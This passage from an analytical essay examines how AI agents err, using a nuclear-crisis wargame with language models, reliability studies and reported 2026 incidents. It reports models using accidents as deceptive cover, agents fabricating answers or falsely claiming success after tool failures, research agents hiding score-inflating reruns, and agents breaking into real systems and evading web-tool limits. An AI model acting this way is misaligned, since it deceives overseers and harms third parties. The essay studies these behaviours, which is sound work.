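The game had no comparable penalty for it. Both sides lost only if they both chose total war in the same turn, and a side that reached total war alone could still win. The software seems to have calculated territory before it checked for accidents, so an accident may not have gained anything for the side that had it, but no rule penalized accidents. Models that tried only to win therefore had little reason to leave a margin for them.

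Payne sees GPT-5.2's choices as restraint that came from its training, because it stopped short of total war even when it faced defeat. It described the strikes at 725 as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Those words describe the strikes as planned, and the passages Payne quotes do not mention that they might go differently. GPT-5.2 thus stopped short of total war without leaving a safe margin, though we cannot call this a failure to plan unless it knew that accidents could change its actions.

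Claude behaved much like GPT-5.2 but was luckier. Payne reports that Claude never went above 850 in any game and calls this a ceiling. It reached exactly 850 ten times. If it chose that rung each time and the accident rate was 15%, as the total number of accidents suggests, the chance of at least one accidental total war was 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At the lowest accident rate, it was still 29%. Some of the ten may have been accidents after Claude chose a lower rung, which would have carried less risk. Even so, Claude avoided total war partly by chance, so comparing its record with GPT-5.2's makes the two models' choices look more different than they were.

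### Silence in a game about winning

No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Two of the 46 accidents ended the game, so the models had at most 44 chances to explain one. If they had disclosed 7% of their accidents, the probability of no disclosures in 44 chances would have been only about 4%. The disclosure rate in this simulation was therefore almost certainly very low, although this calculation treats accidents as independent, and those within the same game were not.

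All three models could foresee how a rival would misread their accidents, which is the fourth test, and they used this ability to bluff. Claude wrote that one accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", since the rival would see both as parts of one strategy. Gemini expected that an accident had made it look "more risk-prone than I actually am" and planned to use that impression to hold territory. GPT-5.2's idea of a "madman" window was similar.

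The rules suggest that it was reasonable to stay silent. Each side could gain territory only if the other lost it, so a side that gave its rival useful information would usually hurt itself. Some of the scenarios also included a warning that a state would lose its allies if it showed any sign of weakness. Admitting that a nuclear strike was a mistake would reveal that the leader had meant to do something milder. Claude worried that another accident "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate".

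A rival might not have believed a confession anyway, because a player could make one whether or not it was true. In the Nottingham experiment, most such claims were false. The rivals in Payne's game had even more reason for doubt, because the signals were often false.

But silence did not always serve the model's aims. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its aim was to protect its alliances while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". If an accident turned its nuclear threat (350) into the first use of a tactical weapon (450), the rules would count later threats against cities in full toward territory, instead of only as ordinary nuclear threats. A model trying to keep the crisis limited would therefore have a reason to explain the accident at once. The paper does not report how many of GPT-5.2's accidents happened in such games.

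Looking reckless may not have helped much either. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions and 27% of explicit conditional threats. Payne does not compare the outcomes of accidents that models tried to exploit with those of other accidents, so we do not know whether the bluffing worked.

A different game would show whether the models can report accidents when they would benefit from doing so. Both sides could lose points whenever either reached total war, which would give them a common interest in stopping escalation. In some games, the software could also confirm to the rival that a report was true. If the models still didn't report accidents, the rules would no longer explain why.

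### Did the models misjudge their rivals?

Payne reports that the models interpreted their rivals' accidents as deliberate aggression. He calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. This is a stronger criticism than saying that the models were wrong, because someone can judge the available evidence correctly and still be wrong about a particular accident.

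The paper supports the charge with two quotations. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed a "consistent escalation bias" and that its signals were unreliable. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns.

Gemini was right that most of the gaps between what Claude announced and what it did were deliberate. If Claude had always meant to do what it announced and had a 15% chance of an accident each turn, four or more accidents would happen in only about one in 450 five-turn stretches. Gemini misread the one accident, but reading it correctly would hardly have changed its view of Claude.

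Claude's general record seems to support the same conclusion. Its actions exceeded its signals 3% of the time at low levels of escalation, 70% of the time between 200 and 500 on the ladder, and 60% of the time above 500. If all of those gaps were deliberate and accidents came on top at a rate of 10%, accidents alone would explain about 4% of the gaps at the middle level. A rival that assumed every gap was deliberate would have been right about the other 96%.

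However, the published rates seem to include accidents. For the game that ended at turn 19, Payne lists GPT-5.2's signal as 725 and its action as 1000, although the 1000 resulted from the accident. If Claude's figures were compiled the same way, some of its apparent deceptions were also accidents.

Accidents may have contributed to as many as half of the cases in which Claude's middle- and high-level actions exceeded the signal. The overall rates and the rates by level together imply that about 44 of Claude's roughly 190 actions were at these levels, and that about 30 of the 44 exceeded the signal. If Claude had a third of the 46 accidents, it had about 15. An accident of a single rung in the nuclear part of the ladder could create a gap, because each rung there is worth at least 50 points, the threshold at which Payne starts to count one. An accident could also lift a low-level action into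 the middle group. The true share is probably smaller than half, because some accidents will have stayed at low levels or enlarged a gap that already existed.

Whether the models' inference was sound therefore depends on how often Claude exceeded its signals when no accident occurred, which the paper does not report. If the rate was close to 70%, a rival had little reason to suspect an accident, but if it was closer to 35%, accidents were common enough that a rival should have considered them.

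The size of the gap between what a player announced and what it did also helps a rival tell an accident from a deliberate choice, because an accident can move an action by three rungs at most. In one game without a deadline, Claude announced that it would deploy tactical weapons (175) and then threatened to destroy cities (850), which is six rungs higher. At least half of that jump must have been deliberate. A rival could infer less from a gap of one or two rungs, because an accident alone could explain it.

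The briefings also encouraged suspicion. Alpha's intelligence report described Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and Beta's described Alpha as an imperialist power. In one scenario, each side was told that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike. By the earlier formula, when the accident rate is 10%, an accident is the more likely explanation only if the observer was already about 90% sure that the other side meant to hold back, and these briefings gave a model little reason to be that sure.

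There is also some evidence that the models considered explanations other than intent. In one assessment of a rival, a model wrote that mismatched signals suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control—we should assume the former". The model recognized an alternative to deception and chose the more cautious assumption, although poor impulse control is still a character trait. GPT-5.2 came closer to the idea of an accident when it raised the possibility that Claude's leaders "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne counts this as an error too, because he thinks Claude exceeded its signals on purpose.

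In the game about a first strike, Claude also wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. It was reasoning about the security dilemma, a famous theory that its training data must have covered many times. This is some evidence that a model can allow for misperception during a crisis, at least when the subject is that familiar.

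The models took accidents to be deliberate, as Kennedy's advisers did in 1962, but the paper does not show that they gave accidents too little weight. A researcher could test this by stopping a game just after an accident and varying only the error rate stated to the rival, as suggested for the repeated games. The researcher could also replace the word "Chose" in the history with a neutral one, such as "Observed".

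### Accidents counted as choices

The accidents in this game could only make an action more severe. Real malfunctions can also make an action less severe, as when a missile fails to launch or an order to advance never arrives. With errors in both directions, Payne could have tested whether a model mistakes unintended restraint for weakness or goodwill. Errors that only increase severity also raise the measured level of escalation, but only in crises that are already dangerous.

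This matters because several of the paper's results treat executed actions as if the models had chosen them. The paper counts GPT-5.2 as reaching total war in two games, or 14% of its games. It also states that Gemini and GPT-5.2 both "proved willing to reach 1000" when it explains why Claude's ceiling must have been learned. In four footnotes, it states that GPT-5.2 chose total war. The main text corrects this more than once and gives the actual choices as 950 and 725. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an article for a general audience, also makes the distinction, counting one deliberate total war and "a couple" of accidental ones.

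The most misleading case is turn 19 of the game about regime survival, where GPT-5.2 announced 725 and chose 725, and an accident created the gap between what it announced and what happened. The paper presents GPT-5.2's play there as deception, in which it built up a reputation for not doing what it announced and then struck.

We can't tell how much the accidents affected the less extreme results. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. An accident can raise an action from 175, 250 or 350 to 450, the threshold for tactical nuclear use, so some of those first uses may have been unintended. But accidents are unlikely to have caused most of them, because three models used such weapons in 64% to 86% of their games and there were at most 46 accidents across all levels. Accidents had a large effect on total war, accounting for two of the three cases.

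A simple correction would be to publish every result twice, once with the chosen actions and once with the executed ones. The first version would describe the models, and the second would describe the crises that resulted from their choices and the accidents. The study recorded accidents in each turn's data, so this should not require new games.

### What changes when the game changes

Each pair of models played each scenario about once, and a model might choose differently if it played again. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. On the questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A single game in which a model keeps silent or misreads an accident is therefore weak evidence about that model, but the same behavior in 18 games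 by three models is much stronger evidence.

Nuclear use also looks less inevitable in the benchmark, where models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. These figures are not comparable to the share of long games in which a weapon was used at some point, because each answer was a single decision with no rival responding. A model that chooses a nuclear option in one turn out of ten will probably do so at least once in a game of 20 turns.

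GPT-5.2's limit just below total war does not seem to be fixed either. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to win against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was certain to win without one. In Payne's game, the rival could strike back, which may be why GPT-5.2 stopped short of total war.

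Other models reacted to details that should not have mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was certain to win anyway, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Touchent's game had no accidents, so it did not test how the models would explain or interpret one. But if the language of a prompt can change whether a model launches, it could also change how the model interprets a rival's launch.

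The most direct challenge to Payne's results concerns the goal given to the models. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the models could set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The two sides found ways out of the crisis without going further than nuclear demonstrations, even when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons against each other only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

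League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than from the models. They do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in the free choice of moves as well as in the goals. They also discuss a competing explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think models learn to escalate from texts about nuclear strategy, which contain far more about threats than about compromise.

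The same dispute applies to the accidents. If the models kept quiet about misfires because of the objective, models that set their own aims should sometimes tell a rival about one. If they kept quiet because of the training texts, models should stay silent whether or not they set their own aims. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. Adding accidents in both directions to those runs, and warning the model about them in half the runs, would show whether the models in Payne's crisis were unable to allow for error or had no reason to.

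## How often agents err, and whether they know it

Researchers set the error rate in the games and the simulated crisis, usually at about 10% of moves, but nobody sets it for agents that do real work. To judge how well the games represent those agents, we need to know how often they err, whether their errors are roughly random and independent, and whether they can tell when they have erred.

### Where real errors come from

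The table gives examples from the glove agreement. The first four rows are execution errors, and the last two are perception errors.

| Source of error | Example | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | On a rare run, the agent writes 2,000 cases instead of 200 | Usually not |
| Failed or half-completed tool call | A network fault delivers an order twice | While the fault lasts |
| Lost context | The agent no longer has a record of Monday's order and places it again | Whenever the record is missing |
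| Ambiguous instruction | "Order the usual amount," after the amount has changed | Until someone rewrites it |
| Misread image | The agent miscounts the boxes in a delivery photo | Often, with the same photo |
| Stale or garbled message | The agent reads last week's stock list | Until a correct one arrives |

Of the causes of agents' errors, random sampling is the closest to pure chance. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word or part of a word at random, with likelier ones picked more often, so the same request can lead to different actions. Rounding differences in a computer's arithmetic can also change the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that researchers have treated such problems as isolated when they are symptoms of a general lack of reliability.

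An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six small or older models the same multi-step tasks twice. Even when every tool worked, the two runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time. A task may have several acceptable results, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that either run contained an error.

Most of the other errors repeat for as long as their cause lasts. Kennedy and the lenient players in the Harvard games gained by waiting for a second observation, but an agent that checks a stale stock list again sees the same wrong number. When an instruction is ambiguous, the agent places the order it selected, so the result is an error only from the hospital's point of view.

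### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this stricter measure, the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

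The drop would be much larger if the errors were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. The extreme case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which in four tries would get about 97.5% of the questions right every time and about 2% wrong every time, so its results would vary on less than 1%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

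Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed answers, while the other three had 11 in total. If both hospitals' agents misread the same delivery photo in the same way, they would agree, but neither could correct the other.

Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little to prevent these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its score on the stricter measure rose only from 67% to 70% for vision, compared with 55% to 97.5% for math and rule-following. In another 8% of wrong answers, a model accepted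 a false premise or missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. An agent could misread an unusual message from a partner in the same way.

Some errors were slips in execution. In 42 cases, a model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one. The smallest models made most of the slips in carrying out simple text procedures.

These error rates probably overstate how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrong. People working alone without tools got 91% right on a sample of one question per family, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested whether people were consistent across repeats and variants.

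### How small errors add up

A single move in a game may take an agent many steps. To place one order, it may have to check the stock, read the agreement, fill in a form and confirm the purchase. If an order takes ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). An error rate of only 1% per step is therefore enough to produce about the 10% error rate in many of the experiments. At the same rate, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time.

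*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

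The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions by asking models to keep a running total, adding one number per turn from a list in the prompt. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes in later turns. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason before they answer.

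Errors that breed further errors come in bursts, which a partner that assumes independent accidents may mistake for hostility.

Correcting errors can make an agent far more reliable on long tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps, immediately notices some of these errors, and redoes those steps with the same 99% chance of success.

| Share of errors noticed | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
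|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Over 100 steps, an agent that catches nine in ten of its errors is about as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many errors and never checks. But catching errors helps this much only on steps that the agent can safely redo. It can repeat a stock check freely, but not a payment. Once Harrow has seen a double order, Avon's correction may come too late to prevent an accusation.

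### Knowing one's own error rate

An agent can know how often it fails without knowing which attempts failed. If it solves 35% of its tasks and estimates a 35% chance of success for each one, its estimates are right on average, but they don't help anyone find the failures.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on 100 difficult coding tasks. Three models tried to solve the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance that the solution worked. The second copy could read the code but not run it. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

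| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterward | Ranking score, ordinary review | Ranking score, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident after an ordinary review and could barely tell successes from failures. Their estimates from before the work began separated the two slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance. During the work, GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell, but by about as much for successes as for failures. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate.

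Asking the second copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With Gemini and Claude, this may also have helped identify failures, but the evidence is weak. With GPT, it lowered estimates for successes and failures by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction based on past results brought GPT's estimates much closer to its actual success rate. So developers can use an agent's past results to give it a good estimate of its error rate, but that alone will not help the agent spot a particular failure.

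Those models date from late 2025, but other studies from 2026 also found overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate with all three methods tested, but it was still useful for ranking cases. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own scores on average. Giving them more information about the task reduced the error, but more reasoning had almost no effect.

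An agent acts on its error rate by taking precautions in proportion to the risk. If it estimates that rate at 1% when it is really 10%, it may take too few precautions. It may also expect its partners to err just as rarely, and so mistake their accidents for hostility.

### Noticing a particular error

An agent can use a forecast of its own success to decide when to stop or ask for help, but not to identify which action went wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has agents predict whether they will finish the task instead of whether the current step is correct, because several actions may be right at any point.

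Kraishan tested whether agents notice individual faults. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, used simulated services such as travel booking and stock trading. Software introduced at most one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of cases when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of comparable cases where nothing was wrong.

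Those false alarms matter when faults are rare. If 1% of results were silently wrong and the rest were correct, only about 2% of the agent's alarms would point to a real fault with Kraishan's rates. An agent that redid a step after every alarm would mostly repeat steps that had worked. That wastes time if the step is a stock check and creates duplicates if it is an order.

Agents that noticed a fault recovered somewhat more often, though not always, than agents that missed the same type of fault, but part of this link reflects differences between models. Versions of the models that reason at length noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions (by 9 percentage points) but changed their next action more often (by 10 points), and they recovered about equally often. Telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no measurable difference.

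Newer models also have this problem. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 tasks each in a simulated home. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not the strongest available. The software sometimes made an action fail without an error message, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. After each step, the agent reported whether it had made progress, lost progress or changed nothing.

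The models usually recognized real progress, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when they had set themselves back. One model dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and inferred that it had eaten the bread, even though the bread was visible on the floor. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash dropped a mop and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

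The agents' stated confidence was somewhat useful, depending on the model. In these step-by-step reports, the ranking score for confidence, measured within individual runs, was 0.82 for GPT-6.1 Terra but 0.50 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user could therefore ask Terra to double-check the steps it reports least confidence in, but Gemini's stated confidence would not help the user choose which steps to check.

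An agent that does not notice a fault may pass it on in its report. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) caused tool failures in 2,100 runs by four models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents gave a correct answer in 46% of runs, asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17%, and admitted failure or gave no result in 37%.

Agents fabricated an answer in 15% of runs when the system denied access to a file, and in 38% when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal. In one run, an agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

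Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger model as a monitor, along with software that checked answers against what the tools had returned. The share of correct answers rose to 56%, and fabricated answers fell to 11%. But such a check would probably not catch the revenue error, because $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch it, the agent would also need to know how many rows to expect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found that agents recover from silent failures more often when software detects a broken requirement and shows them ways to repair it.

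Avon's agent faced the same difficulty as the agents that received incomplete data, because its log contained no error message to react to.

### Reporting a known error

When an agent wrongly reports success, many tests do not show whether it missed the failure or noticed it and reported success anyway. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on simulated personal apps. Agents built to signal when they were done falsely claimed success in 76% of their failures. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within each set of tasks.

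*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by showing models a failed tool call and then asking them to reply to the user. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 100 such requests under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success. Telling the models to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%.

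Most of the false claims came after pressure from the user. When the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, 85% of replies from the first three models tested falsely claimed success. False claims were also common when the user asked the model to hide the failure, but they almost never followed neutral requests. The models could therefore report a visible failure accurately. The wording of the request strongly affected whether they did, though the tasks also differed between these conditions.

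Giving agents a place to report problems does not help if they ignore it, as they often did in Li's experiment on duplicate requests. Common benchmarks give developers little reason to change this behavior. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that these benchmarks give a fabricated answer and an honest report of failure the same score if neither solves the task.

Agents can also leave out something that they know makes their results look better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training language models. The goal was to match the gains of a recent human method that the agents had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of those gains, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

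Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both overstated their results and the originality of their methods in their write-ups. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance differences between runs could make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

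Owen and Bye do not settle whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior, and their result comes from two models on one research problem. Still, the models had the information they needed to report accurately, as Payne's models did when the software notified them of their accidents. A better log would have helped Avon's agent, but it would not fix a report that omits information the agent already has.

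## Deployed agents and the effect of scale

An agent that errs in one interaction out of a thousand is far more reliable than the players in most of the games, whose moves flipped once in every eight or ten. But companies run many copies of the same agent, and at that error rate a million interactions a day produce a thousand accidents. The harm from these accidents depends partly on how often other parties retaliate.

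### How far one accident can spread

The numbers in this part are an illustration, not an estimate. Let m be the average number of hostile responses that one hostile-looking act provokes. An accident then provokes m responses, those provoke m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the average chain, including the accident, has

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

events.

| m | Average events per chain | Events a day from 1,000 accidents |
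|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 or more | No finite average | No finite average |

When m is above 1, some chains never end on their own. If m is 1.5 and responses occur independently, about 58% of chains go on forever.

Two tit-for-tat players answer every defection with one defection, so m is 1 and their feud lasts until another error interrupts it. If both forgive one defection in three, m is ⅔ and the average chain has three events. In trials by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B retaliated 74% of the time after the other player exploited it. At that rate, a chain would average almost four events. In the more rewarding Harvard games with errors, people retaliated after only 23% to 37% of first defections. If they treated later defections the same way, which they probably would not, a chain would average at most 1.6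 events.

A rule that ends feuds between two agents can fail in a larger group. Suppose three hospitals share the wholesaler, so when one orders the whole stock, the other two run short. If each still forgives one defection in three, an accident provokes 4/3 retaliations on average instead of 2/3, and the feud can grow. The formula is too simple for this case, because two hospitals that retaliate in the same week compete for the same gloves. Still, when an act harms more parties, each of them has to be more forgiving to keep a feud from growing.

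### When many copies make the same mistake

If the thousand daily accidents were independent, their number would vary little from day to day. The standard deviation would be about 32, and a day with 1,200 accidents would almost never happen. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Suppose every copy misreads a certain supplier notice, which goes out on one day in a thousand. The average would still be a thousand accidents a day, but a million would happen on the day of the notice and none on the other 999 days.

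A model can repeat an unwanted action when it is put in the same situation many times. In a 2026 safety test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left its internet access on. The model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a thousand copies with the same task would do so about 200 times. The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

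Models from different companies also share mistakes, as they did on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying agents from several companies therefore gives less protection against errors than it seems to.

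Shared errors also make accidents look coordinated. Suppose ten hospitals' agents all double their orders on the same Monday. An observer who believes each agent errs independently 1% of the time would put the probability of ten simultaneous accidents at 1 in 10²⁰ and conclude that the hospitals had planned it. A faulty software update would be a much better explanation. But the company can fix all ten agents with one correction, which is impossible when ten people make unrelated mistakes.

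### The crash of May 6, 2010

Automated systems have already set each other off in financial markets. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterward. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the two federal market regulators, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010):

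1. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them again.
3. Few other buyers remained, so these programs passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
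4. All this trading raised the volume, and the first program responded by selling faster.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The firm's program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the firm more than five hours.

Every program in this sequence followed its instructions, so there was no execution error. The selling program's mistake was closer to misperception, because it used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb when much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. No program was retaliating, because none of them represented hostile acts. The crash is good evidence that automated reactions can amplify each other within minutes, but not that agents will mistake accidents for attacks.

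The regulators also missed a trader who was deliberately sending false signals, even though their account drew on complete trading records. Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation using large orders that he meant to cancel, and the US authorities said that he had contributed to that day's imbalance.

### What agents did on other people's websites

Many incidents with language model agents became public in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified the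 government agencies whose websites were involved.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it came to a page about the murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not mention other forms.

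In a more serious case in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. The breach happened on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, and told Services Australia on September 10. OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

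Neither case was an execution error, because the software did what the agents requested. Claude chose to send the form, and the OpenAI agent chose to break in. But the companies had not chosen these acts, so for them the acts were accidents, like the unauthorized shots in RAND's study.

In other cases, the agent was misinformed about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four intrusions into real organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, so the incidents were not independent.

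This misinformation explains only part of what Claude did. When Anthropic edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. In some of the original incidents, though, models tried to stop the task.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, and that two of the newest, which OpenAI rated critical, came to light only months after they happened. The most severe case was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

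We can't calculate an error rate from these reports. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents in its October review nor the share of runs in which they occurred. There may be many more incidents than those described, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by the news site Axios that the leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

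### What the recipients could tell

The Philadelphia police received a short message that seemed to come from a witness. Nothing in it showed that a program had written it or that the program's owner had not wanted it sent. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. If a detective had read it and found it false, a lying witness would have been a more obvious explanation than a software test.

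On the Medicare server, the agent read parts of program files, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. A human intruder preparing an attack might do the same. These actions would not have revealed the agent's actual task, research on medical spending. Services Australia had good reason to treat any intrusion as hostile.

Both recipients therefore depended on the companies for an explanation, which came late. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that almost three months had passed before officials learned of the breaches. Delay can also change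 how people interpret an accident, because months of silence make a company seem to be hiding something.

In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it, and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

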